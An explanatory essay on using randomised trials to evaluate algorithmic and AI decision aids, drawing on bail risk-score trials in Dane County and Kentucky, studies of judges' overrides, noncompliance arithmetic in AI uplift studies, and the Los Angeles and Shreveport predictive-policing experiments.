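The trials produced an early report but no credible answer. Griffin, Greiner and colleagues (2018) wrote the report, *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*, at the request of the foundation that had funded the assessment, but declined to endorse the report's figures. Only 234 of 607 cases in the Linn County data had finished, and 4,266 of 6,690 in Polk County. Adding more cases that finished early would not have solved the problem, because cases that finish within months probably involve lighter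 charges and defendants with shorter criminal records than other cases do.

Before the report appeared, Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, had ordered state agencies to stop taking part after 31 December 2018. She gave the order earlier that year, when she vetoed a budget provision that would have banned the assessment from July 2018. Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts*, which openly criticises the decision, adds that a state law barred courts from using the assessment from July 2019 unless the legislature authorised it. Reynolds had said that the state should study the pilot's results before deciding on its future, but stopping it early left too little to study. No final results from either county appear to have followed, so there is still no sister trial to check Dane County's result against.

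### The outcomes nobody sees

Comparing crime rates shows whether the printout made the public safer, but not whether it made the commissioner's decisions more accurate. To judge accuracy, a researcher would need to know what each person would have done if released on a signature bond. Nobody can know this for people who got cash bail, because some stayed in jail and those who paid had money at stake. This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

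The interim counts for new crime, which Imai and colleagues published, show how misleading the visible outcomes can be.

| Decision and what followed | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail, new crime | 53 | 57 |
| Cash bail, no new crime | 185 | 186 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

In the group without the printout, 30% of people with signature bonds committed a new crime, compared with 22% of people with cash bail. These rates are consistent with two explanations. The commissioner may have set cash bail for safer people, which would be a bad mistake, or he may have set it for more dangerous people and the bail restrained them.

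They also leave his accuracy very uncertain. Two kinds of decision count as errors here: a signature bond followed by a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would have committed none. Of the 943 cases he decided without the printout, 211 were errors of the first kind. Anywhere from none to all of the 238 cash bail cases could have been errors of the second kind. His error rate was therefore somewhere between 22% and 48%.

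### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some researchers get around selective labels by comparing judges who release more people with judges who release fewer. The best-known example is Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *Human decisions and machine predictions* (2018). Cases must reach judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar people. Researchers can then use the lenient judges' cases to see how some of the people a strict judge would have detained behave after release.

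Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 commit a new crime. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. A researcher has an algorithm pick the ten people who look most dangerous among the lenient judge's 90 releases, and six of those ten did commit a new crime. If the court had detained all ten, 80 people would have been free and 12 would have committed a crime. The algorithm does better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

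Besides random assignment of cases, a fair comparison requires that judges affect crime only through the decision to release, not through, say, the supervision they order. It also requires that the lenient judge be no better than the strict one at noticing signs of danger that the file leaves out. The algorithm's total of 20 detained people includes ten whom the lenient judge chose. If that judge chose them well from how they behaved in court, the judge's skill makes the algorithm's results look better.

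The method would have been of little use in Dane County, where one commissioner heard nearly all the cases. It also compares an algorithm's choices with a judge's, so it cannot show whether a judge decides better after seeing the algorithm's advice, which is what the trial tested.

### How random assignment removes the unknown

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title as Imai's talk, showed that a randomised trial can measure the change in accuracy even though it cannot measure accuracy itself. Let $Z=1$ if the commissioner has the printout and $Z=0$ if he does not. Let $D=0$ stand for a signature bond and $D=1$ for cash bail. Let $Y(0)=1$ if the person would commit a new crime after a signature bond, and $Y(0)=0$ if not. The error rate in group $z$ is then

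$$M_z = P(D=0,\,Y(0)=1 \mid Z=z) + P(D=1,\,Y(0)=0 \mid Z=z).$$

The first term is visible, because it counts people who got a signature bond and committed a crime. The second counts unnecessary cash bail and is invisible. But everyone who would have committed no crime got either cash bail or a signature bond, so

$$P(D=1,\,Y(0)=0 \mid Z=z) = P(Y(0)=0 \mid Z=z) - P(D=0,\,Y(0)=0 \mid Z=z).$$

The only unknown on the right is $P(Y(0)=0 \mid Z=z)$, the share of the group who would have committed no crime after a signature bond. Random assignment makes this share the same in both groups, apart from chance. It therefore disappears when one error rate is subtracted from the other. Writing $Y$ for the outcome that was recorded,

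$$\begin{aligned} M_1 - M_0 = {}& [P(D=0,Y=1 \mid Z=1) - P(D=0,Y=0 \mid Z=1)] \\ &- [P(D=0,Y=1 \mid Z=0) - P(D=0,Y=0 \mid Z=0)]. \end{aligned}$$

For each group, a researcher takes the share who got a signature bond and committed a crime, and subtracts the share who got a signature bond and committed no crime. The difference between the two groups' results is the change in the error rate. This works because both groups contain the same proportion of people who would commit no crime if given a signature bond. If the printout leads the commissioner to give signature bonds to more of these people, he must set unnecessary bail for fewer of them.

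With the interim counts for new crime,

$$\frac{202-503}{948} - \frac{211-494}{943} \approx -0.3175 + 0.3001 \approx -0.017.$$

The printout appears to have reduced errors by 1.7 percentage points, but with a standard error of about 3.7 points, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from roughly −9 to +5.5 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose estimates also adjust for details of each case, likewise found no significant improvement.

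This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Someone who thinks unnecessary bail is half as bad as a release followed by a crime can give it half the weight. In these data, releases followed by a crime fell by about 1.1 points and unnecessary bail by about 0.7, so any weighting gives a small improvement that could easily be due to chance.

A more serious limitation is how a correct decision is defined. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime after a signature bond, even if that person would also commit one after cash bail. A tool could therefore make decisions more accurate by their measure without preventing any crime. Classifying cases as safe, risky or preventable avoids this problem but requires further assumptions. To estimate the effect on each type precisely, Imai and colleagues had to assume that the data contained everything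 relevant that the commissioner knew. They doubted this because defence lawyers sometimes told him about a person's job or family.

### What the trial can show about AI deciding alone

No group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone, but researchers can still calculate what the score would have recommended in every case and compare it with the commissioner's decision. When the score and the commissioner agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their error rates comes only from the cases where they disagree.

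In the 943 cases where the commissioner did not see the printout, he granted a signature bond 195 times when the score recommended cash bail. The outcomes of those cases show whether he or the score was right. In another 89 cases he set cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what those people would have done under a signature bond. These unknown outcomes do not cancel out this time, because the trial has no group in which the score's decisions took effect. Researchers can only bound the result by calculating it once as if the score had been right in all 89 cases and once as if the commissioner had. Using this group alone, the bounds are about 19 percentage points apart.

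Data from the cases where the commissioner saw the printout can narrow the bounds. He set bail against a recommendation of a signature bond in 7.4% of those cases, compared with 9.4% of the cases where he didn't see it. Fewer outcomes are therefore unknown, and because cases were assigned at random, what researchers learn from this group applies to both groups. The bounds are then at most about 15 points apart.

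For violent crime, even the crude version shows that the score would have made more errors than the commissioner. Only 36 people with signature bonds in the group without the printout committed a violent crime. The assumptions most favourable to the score are that all 36 were among the 195 for whom it had recommended cash bail, and that it was right in all 89 cases with unknown outcomes. The commissioner was then wrong about those 36 and right about the other 159, so the score would still have made $159 - 36 - 89 = 34$ more errors than the commissioner, or 3.6% of all cases.

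That result depends on how bad each kind of error is considered to be. Violent crime is rare, so advice that often recommends bail will usually be wrong about any one person, yet a court might accept many unnecessary bails to prevent one assault. A 2024 preprint of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports that, for violent crime, the commissioner did better than the score if an unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which did better. They did not show the score to be better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

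The preprint also tests Llama 3, a language model that had no part in the original trial. The researchers gave it only the facts used to calculate the score and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was harsher than the commissioner and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. The comparison was uneven because the commissioner had also read a police account of the arrest and heard from both lawyers. Because the interim data are public, researchers could test a current model the same way without running another trial, although it would still lack the information from the hearing.

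Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which the printout was worth providing. They considered only simple rules based on the scores. The best rule gave the commissioner a printout only when a person had fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. Compared with never providing the printout, this rule reduced the error rate by an estimated 1 percentage point.

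### When the printout affects more than the decision

The cancellation relies on single blinding, meaning that the arrested person does not know whether the commissioner has the printout. More exactly, the printout must affect the person's behaviour only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption fails if a judge tells people about the recommendation and knowing about it changes how they act.

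In Dane County, the commissioner ordinarily mentioned the printout when announcing his decision, with the arrested person in the room, according to Greiner and colleagues. If he was about to finish without mentioning it, a court employee often brought it up. A person who hears that a score marks them as high risk might take more care, or might give up on the case. Either reaction would make people with the same bond behave differently in the two groups.

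The share who would have committed no crime after a signature bond would then differ between the groups, and the estimate would be wrong by that difference. If hearing about the score led two more people per hundred to stay out of trouble, the apparent 1.7-point fall in errors would actually be a 0.3-point rise. There is no evidence of an effect that large, and most people probably cared more about going home than about the score. But the estimate is so close to zero that even a small violation of the assumption can change its sign.

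The printout could also have affected other conditions of release. Its recommendation covered supervision as well as bail, so the commissioner might have ordered closer monitoring in response without changing the bond. An analysis that records only the choice between a signature bond and cash bail would miss this effect.

None of these problems affects the simple comparison of 28% with 27%. It measures the combined effect of every way the printout could have changed behaviour, so it needs no blinding, but it cannot show which of those ways mattered.

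### Applying the design to AI assistance

A trial of AI advice should measure the decision and the outcome separately. Because the lab recorded both the commissioner's decisions and crime, it could tell whether he ignored the printout or followed it to no effect. Without the crime data, the county might have counted his shift towards the advice as a success. A hospital that gives doctors a diagnostic model should likewise record both the treatment they choose and how the patient does.

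Researchers should first ask whether the decision can change the outcome. Suppose a model advises doctors on whether to admit patients, and one patient in twenty recovers only if admitted. If the advice leads doctors to admit an extra fifth of those patients, the recovery rate rises by one percentage point. Researchers might learn this from an earlier study of admission itself, before anyone pays for a trial of the model. The hospital could then test the model on a decision that affects the outcome for more patients.

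Randomising case by case suits advice that people use once and then forget. It suits a language model less well if people learn from its explanations and apply the lessons to later cases without it, as Hanson may have done with a much simpler tool. Randomising people or teams instead avoids this problem but requires many more of them. The Dane County trial was also slow. Its final results came more than six years after it began, and a language model would be obsolete long before then. The design would be more practical with outcomes that appear within weeks.

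Selective labels also arise when programmers review proposed changes to software. Faults in live use come to light only for approved changes, and nobody learns whether a rejected change would have worked. A company could randomly choose which proposals its reviewers check with an AI, then apply the same subtraction to the approved changes that failed and those that worked. The programmers who write the changes must not know which ones the AI will help check, because they may write those more carefully, and the two groups of proposals would then no longer be alike.

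## When people ignore the tool, or use it without permission

Courts have the longest record of what people do with algorithmic advice that they may ignore. The Dane County commissioner, for example, decided against the printed recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where he had it. People in a trial of AI assistance are often just as free to ignore the tool. Some who are given it don't use it, and some assigned to work without it use it anyway. Both make the two groups more alike, so the difference between them usually understates what the tool does for those who use it.

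### What judges did with risk scores

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, but for decades judges saw a defendant's risk level without any advice on how to act on it. In June 2011 a new law required them to consider the level and recommended that they set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Those two levels covered 90% of cases, yet judges had been releasing only 32% of these defendants without money bail, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

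Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared the trend in bail decisions before and after the law. The share of people released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, The Intercept (2020) reports, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. A trial that ended after six months would have measured the judges' behavior when their compliance was highest.

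Many defendants pay bail and go home, so release and release without bail are different outcomes. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the advice. It rose by 4, so a forecast that assumed judges would comply would have overstated the law's effect about ninefold.

A before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed at the time, including changes in arrests. To account for this, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used high-risk defendants as a comparison group, because the law gave no advice about them. The high-risk level began at 14 on a scale from 0 to 24. Defendants who scored 13 and 14 were much alike, but only those who scored 13 came with advice to be lenient. Lenient decisions rose by about 40% for cases just below the cutoff,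 relative to those just above it.

Some of that rise could have come from judges who had never looked at the risk levels until the law made them. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the advice does not. Judges' decisions jumped at that line both before and after the law, and comparing the two jumps implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimated the effect of the advice itself at 30 to 40%. The likely reason is that a judge who follows official advice takes less of the blame if a released person commits a crime. The wording of a tool's output can therefore change how much people use it, even when the prediction stays the same.

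In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants benefited less from the advice than white defendants with identical scores. Most of the gap arose because judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the advice. An average effect would not show this, so a trial should report how much each group benefits as well as how often officials follow the tool overall.

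Virginia gives its judges risk scores at sentencing, partly to reduce the prison population. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but incarceration did not fall overall and public safety did not detectably improve. Judges were more likely to follow advice to be lenient when the defendant was white.

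A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions seems more favourable. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that the advice made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This is compatible with the earlier result, because low-risk offenders can benefit while the total stays the same if people with high scores serve longer. Adopting a score can also change overall outcomes. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, compared people booked just before and just after a Texas county adopted a risk score, and found that pretrial detention fell.

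### Did the judges' overrides improve on the algorithm?

A judge who knows something relevant that the score leaves out has good reason to override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested how often overrides were justified, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release.

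Some judges prefer to release more people than the algorithm's designers did, which is not a mistake in prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. The algorithm released the people with the lowest scores. The outcome was misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

The selective labels problem arises here too, but the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so the researchers could estimate what the detained people would have done if released. Suppose that, among people below some score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 18%, the estimated misconduct rate if the court followed the algorithm and released everyone below that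 score.

By this method, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. In a survey, the 10% who beat the algorithm said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people just after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

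These results depend heavily on extending the line. If researchers don't extend it and assume only the best and worst cases for the people detained, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. However, Angelova and colleagues got similar answers from several ways of extending the line. In Dane County, by contrast, the commissioner made fewer errors than the score on violent crime if unnecessary bail counted as equally serious. A researcher therefore can't tell from a low rate of agreement with a tool whether the tool or its users are at fault.

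### The arithmetic of partial use

A randomised trial can still give a clear answer when people don't do as they are told, if the researchers record who used the AI. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to use an AI on a task and 1,000 to work without it, but only 80% of the AI group use it and 20% of the control group use it anyway. The success rate is 4 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the control group, and this difference is the intention-to-treat effect.

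The invented numbers below show how that result could arise. Researchers would see only the totals and who used the AI, because they cannot tell which type most people are.

| Type of person | Number in each group | Successes in AI group | Successes in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI whatever the assignment | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Uses AI only if assigned to it | 600 | 280 | 240 |
| Never uses AI | 200 | 60 | 60 |
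| Total | 1,000 | 480 | 440 |

Assignment changes nothing for the people who always or never use AI. The whole difference of 40 successes comes from the 600 compliers, who use it if and only if they are assigned to it. Their gain is 40 out of 600, or 6.7 points. Researchers can calculate this from what they observe. Let $Z$ be 1 for people assigned to the AI and 0 for the others, $A$ be 1 for people who use it, and $Y$ be 1 for success. Then

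$$\text{complier effect} = \frac{E[Y \mid Z=1]-E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[A \mid Z=1]-E[A \mid Z=0]} = \frac{0.48-0.44}{0.80-0.20} \approx 0.067.$$

Contamination shrinks both the intention-to-treat effect and the difference in AI use between the groups, which is the number it is divided by. If half of the control group used the AI instead of a fifth, and the extra users gained 6.7 points like the other compliers, the intention-to-treat effect would fall from 4 points to 2. The complier effect would stay at 6.7 points, but it would be harder to measure because the division also magnifies the margin of error. A trial with partial use therefore needs more people.

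### Why dropping rule-breakers misleads

Removing everyone who broke the rules and comparing the rest can overstate the tool's effect. In the example, that leaves 800 people who used the AI as assigned, of whom 420 succeeded, and 800 who worked without it as assigned, of whom 300 succeeded. The difference is 15 percentage points, more than twice the true effect on compliers.

Random assignment made the original groups alike, but the remaining groups differ. In this example, only the AI group still includes the people who always use AI, who are unusually good at the task, and only the control group still includes the people who never use AI, who are unusually bad at it.

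The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the people who always use AI turn to it because they are struggling, and only 20 of the 200 in each group succeed. The intention-to-treat effect is still 4 points, and the complier effect is still 6.7. But after the same exclusions, 300 of the remaining 800 people in each group succeed, so the AI seems to have no effect.

Some of the uplift researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested monitoring the control group and removing anyone who used a language model. Others suggested an "amnesty" after the study, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers could exclude their data. The amnesty is a good idea, but researchers should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to and use the admissions to estimate how many people in the control group used AI. In the first example, dropping only the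 200 rule-breakers from the control group would raise the measured effect from 4 points to 10.5.

### When the division gives the wrong answer

Dividing by the difference in use assumes that assignment affects results only through use of the AI. This assumption fails if the AI group also receives training that would help without the AI. If the training alone raises success by 1 point for everyone in that group, only 3 of the 4 points come from the AI, and the complier effect is 5 points rather than 6.7. The assumption also fails if people in the control group become discouraged when they learn they won't get the tool.

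A more common failure in AI trials is that rule-breakers in the control group use a different model. People who always use AI then get the study's model in one group and a free chatbot in the other, so assignment does change their results. If the study's model helps them by 3 points more than the chatbot does, they account for $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ of the 4 points. The other 3.4 points come from the compliers, whose gain is then $3.4/0.6$, or about 5.7 points.

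Some people also use the AI more than others. If researchers count only people who sent it at least 20 messages, they might record use of 50% in one group and 10% in the other. The formula would then give 10 points, because it counts lighter users' gains as heavy users' gains. A low threshold, such as any use, avoids this error, but the result is then an average over light and heavy use.

The division also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they were assigned. Economists call this monotonicity, and Angelova and colleagues trace it to work by Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist in 1994. It could fail in a workplace if some people dislike the company's monitored AI enough to avoid it when told to use it, but open a chatbot on their phones when told to work without AI. Suppose 5% of people behave like this and would gain 24 points from AI, while 65% are compliers who gain 8. The remaining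 30% are split equally between people who always use AI and people who never do. Use is still 80% in the group told to use AI and 20% in the group told not to, and the intention-to-treat effect is $0.65 \times 8 - 0.05 \times 24 = 4$ points. Dividing by the difference in use still gives $4 / 0.6 \approx 6.7$ points, which is too low for the compliers and far too low for the people who do the opposite of what they were assigned.

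Monotonicity is harder to defend when researchers compare judges instead of randomising a tool. It would require the judges in the mid-Atlantic city to be equally good at predicting misconduct, and the main finding there was that they were not. Angelova and colleagues chose a method that does not require monotonicity.

### The effect of offering, using and using well

Employers deciding whether to buy a tool need the intention-to-treat effect, because they can offer the tool but can't make people use it well, or at all. In Kentucky, the law's effect was the 4-point rise in releases that followed, even if it could have achieved more. An intention-to-treat effect applies elsewhere only if people there would use the tool about as much as the people in the study did.

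The complier effect is more relevant to someone deciding whether to start using an AI, and to a determined attacker, who will not leave a useful tool unused. But it is an average over only the people whose behaviour the assignment changed, and in a study of volunteers those may be people with a mild interest in AI. The trial cannot measure how the AI affects people who would have used it either way, and they may be the most skilled users.

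Neither effect shows what people could achieve by using the AI well. Comparing skilful users with clumsy ones within the AI group would be unfair, because the skilful users would probably have done better without the AI too. Researchers can instead randomise training as well as access, which gives four groups. Suppose that 40% succeed with neither, 41% with training alone, 44% with the AI alone and 52% with both. Access then adds 4 percentage points for untrained people and 11 for trained ones.

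### Keeping AI out of the control group

One of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more cheating in AI studies than in drug trials, because patients who aren't given a new drug usually can't get it elsewhere. But anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. The practitioners suggested giving participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network and rewarding people for following the rules. They also suggested testing the two groups at different times or recruiting people who don't know one another, to keep the AI group from passing on what it learned.

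Each of these measures makes the study less like ordinary work. A restricted laptop is reasonable for a two-day test in a laboratory, but few companies would impose one on their programmers for three months. Longer and more realistic studies will therefore have some contamination, and researchers should plan to measure it.

Logs on a managed laptop record how often people use AI there and what they ask, but they miss use on personal phones. An amnesty question can reveal some of that use, although not everyone will admit it. People are more likely to answer honestly if researchers promise that answers will not affect pay, and keep that promise. If 20% of the control group admit to using AI and the true share is 40%, the complier effect in the earlier example is $4/0.4 = 10$ points, not 6.7. Researchers can repeat the calculation with several plausible rates of hidden use and report the range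 of results.

### Differences in skill with AI

Two people who both count as users may get very different results from the same model if one checks its answers and asks again while the other copies the first reply. In a small trial, chance could put most of the skilled users in one group. Researchers can prevent this by testing people's skill with AI before assignment and randomising within each skill level. If the study is large enough, they can also report the effect at each level.

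Other practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they recruit only people who already have some skill with the tool, or give an introductory course. Both reduce the number of people who fail because they don't know how to use it. But a study of competent users doesn't estimate the effect of giving the AI to everyone, and a one-hour course is a poor substitute for months of practice. Researchers should measure skill before the study begins, because people who did well with the AI may rate themselves as more skilled afterwards.

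### Models that change during the study

Unlike most treatments in a trial, a commercial language model can change without the researchers changing it, because its developer can alter the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or its tools without telling anyone. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study described this problem to Paskov and colleagues. When the team began designing the experiment, publicly available models could run code and install programming tools. The same model later refused far more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The researcher said that such a change during a three-month study would mean comparing "apples and oranges".

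Suppose a model raises success by 12 points in the first half of a study, and then an update makes it refuse so often that the gain drops to 2. If equal numbers take part in each half, the study reports a gain of 7 points, which is wrong for both versions. The comparison between the groups is still fair if researchers randomised people throughout. If people in the AI group have different versions at the same time, researchers cannot tell which version each person used unless they recorded it.

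The best way to keep the model from changing during a study is to use a frozen version that the developer agrees to keep available until the study ends. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends fixing the version. Researchers can also use a model whose weights they can download, since a copy on their own computers changes only when they change it. If neither option is available, they can send the model the same test questions every day and note when its answers or refusals shift. They can then make separate estimates of the effect before and after the change, though each will be based on fewer people.

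Logs should distinguish people who never asked the AI for help from people who asked and were refused. Both groups may finish the task without the AI's help, but a developer can learn whether its safeguards worked only from the refusals.

### Expectations

People who use a language model know they are using one, whereas patients in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it. What people expect from the model can change their results. Someone who expects great help may persist longer with a hard task, or may stop checking the answers. Someone in the control group may assume the task is hopeless without AI.

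Researchers can still hide group assignments from markers and data analysts, although a marker may recognise a chatbot's style. Removing names and putting answers into a standard format helps, as does using an outcome that needs no judgement, such as whether a program runs.

Researchers can also give both groups a chatbot without revealing which model it is. This evens out expectations if people can't guess the model from its answers, but, like METR's trial of Fable 5, it only compares two models. Researchers who want a control group without AI can ask everyone before assignment how much they think AI would help, then check whether the effect is larger among people who expected more help. Those people may also be better at using AI, so a larger effect would not prove that expectations caused it.

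Whether participants' expectations are a problem depends on the claim being tested. An employer may be content to count the extra effort of enthusiastic staff, since they will bring the same enthusiasm to their work, at least until it fades. A developer who wants to know how much a model adds to a person's own abilities needs to exclude that effort from the estimate.

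## Randomising places: the predictive policing trials

A police patrol affects everyone on the street it passes, so researchers can't give it to one resident and withhold it from the next. They have to randomise whole places or whole days. A city has only a handful of police districts to randomise, and treating one place can change the results in another, which is called interference. Burglars who notice the patrols can move to streets in the comparison group, and officers who work in both groups can carry what they learn from one to the other.

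Trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia handled these problems differently. Their results also seem to conflict on whether crime forecasts reduce crime, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what the police were doing in the comparison groups.

### An algorithm against crime analysts

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, compared an algorithm with the crime analysts who already did the same job. In three Los Angeles police divisions, an analyst and the algorithm each drew a daily map with twenty boxes per shift, each 150 by 150 metres. A random number then decided which map officers used for the next 24 hours. The maps looked the same except for the positions of the boxes, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers spent their spare patrol time in the boxes and chose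 their own tactics. The trial covered 510 patrol days in total across the three divisions.

The algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the rate of crime in box $n$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_n^i)}.$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the box's long-run crime rate. Each past crime, at time $t_n^i$, adds risk that fades at rate $\omega$, and $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers. The map shows the twenty boxes with the highest rates.

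Patrols can prevent the crimes that a map predicts, so Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy with maps that officers never received. In Kent, England, where police used none of the maps, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes in one division and 6.8% in another, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's boxes. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the figures were 4.7% for the algorithm and 2.1% for the analyst.

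The analysts were a credible baseline for current practice because they were working staff using their normal methods. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the maps, mostly studying where known offenders lived and worked. But the analysts were not a demanding baseline. Marking the boxes with the most crimes in the past seven days would have captured 2.9% of crimes in Southwest. No analyst did significantly better than that method in any division, and the algorithm beat both the analysts and the method.

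### Where the 7.4% comes from

The best-known result of the Los Angeles trial is that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%. This figure does not compare algorithm days with analyst days. Mohler and colleagues instead fitted the equation

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the number of crimes on day $i$ in division $j$ and $X_{ij}$ is the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, every 1,000 minutes went with about one crime fewer. At the average level of patrol, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4% of the 58 that the equation predicts with no patrol in the boxes. On analyst days the slope was about half as steep and not statistically significant.

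However, the patrol minutes were not randomised. Officers went to the boxes when they had no calls to answer, so they probably had less time to patrol them on days with more crime. That alone could produce a negative slope, even if the patrols prevented no crime. The results also don't show that the slope on algorithm days differs from the slope on analyst days. Only the first is statistically significant, but the gap between them is about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7.

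Random assignment protects a simpler comparison, which anyone can make from the crime counts in the paper:

| Division | Crimes per day, algorithm's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days. If crimes occur independently of one another, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% lower to 5% higher. The algorithm was clearly better at predicting crime, but the trial did not establish whether using it reduced crime more.

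Another reason to doubt the 7.4% is that the algorithm's boxes in Southwest contained only 4.7% of the division's crime when officers weren't using its map. Preventing all of those crimes would not have lowered the total by 7.4%, so patrols would also have had to deter crime outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues think this is plausible, since an offender who sees an officer may avoid committing crimes for several hours.

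Mohler and colleagues disclose that two of the seven authors co-founded PredPol, which sells predictive policing services, and that five of the seven held its stock. The other two worked for the police forces in the study. These ties matter mainly for the choice of analysis, because the regression makes the product look better than the direct comparison does. They are no reason to distrust the random assignment or the crime counts.

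### Randomising days

The Los Angeles trial used a crossover design, in which the same units experience both conditions at different times. Each division had the same officers and streets on algorithm days as on analyst days, so differences between neighbourhoods could not bias the result. The design also gave the researchers 510 days to compare instead of three divisions.

The weakness of this design is that one day's patrols may affect the next day's crime. Suppose that using the algorithm's map for a day prevents one crime that day and half a crime the day after. If the police alternate the maps strictly, every analyst day follows an algorithm day and has half a crime fewer as a result, so the measured difference is only half a crime. If they toss a coin each morning, as the Los Angeles trial in effect did, both kinds of day are equally likely to follow an algorithm day, so the measured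 difference is one crime. That is the correct same-day effect, but a force that used the algorithm every day would prevent 1.5 crimes a day.

Researchers could measure the full 1.5 by keeping each map for a week and ignoring the first day of each week as a buffer. But 510 days make only about 73 weeks, so the estimate would be much less precise. Mohler and colleagues suggest both buffer days and weekly assignment for future trials. They thought the problem was probably small in their own trial, citing evidence that the effect of a patrol lasts about two hours.

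A crossover also lets people notice the switch. On average, 97% of the algorithm's boxes in Southwest reappeared on its map the next day, compared with 27% of the analyst's, so an attentive officer might have realised that there were two kinds of map. Officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the algorithm's boxes and 552 in the analysts', a difference that could be due to chance.

### Randomising districts in Shreveport

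The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, randomised districts instead. It picked four high-crime and two moderate-crime districts, then chose half of each group by lot to receive forecast maps from June to December 2012. According to RAND, which evaluated the trial in 2014, the maps marked block-sized cells where a statistical model estimated at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the coming month. The forecasts overstated the risk. When the department checked them against earlier data, only 20% of the marked cells had a crime in a given month.

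Officers in the forecast districts worked overtime in the marked cells. The comparison districts also used overtime to fight property crime, but sent officers to recent crime clusters shown on conventional maps. The comparison districts used 5,999 officer-hours, and the forecast districts used 5,233.

Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 offences per forecast district and 24 per comparison district. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so the trial detected no effect. RAND calculated that the trial could reliably detect only a fall in crime of about 30% or more.

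With so few districts, even a perfect result would have been weak evidence. There were only twelve ways to draw two of the four high-crime districts and one of the other two. If the forecasts had no effect, the draw that made them look best would have come up one time in twelve. Researchers usually want that probability to be one in twenty or less before they rule out luck.

The National Institute of Justice, the federal agency that funded the trial, states in the abstract of its *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) that all the treatment districts "adhered to the prediction model as envisioned". RAND agrees, but the prediction model was only the part of the plan that covered making and distributing the maps. The plan for what officers should do with the maps largely failed. Commanders never held the monthly meetings at which they were to agree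 on tactics, and patrol hours fell from 1,149 in June to 351 in December. The abstract and the National Institute of Justice's shorter summary of the trial both list failed implementation among the possible reasons for the null result.

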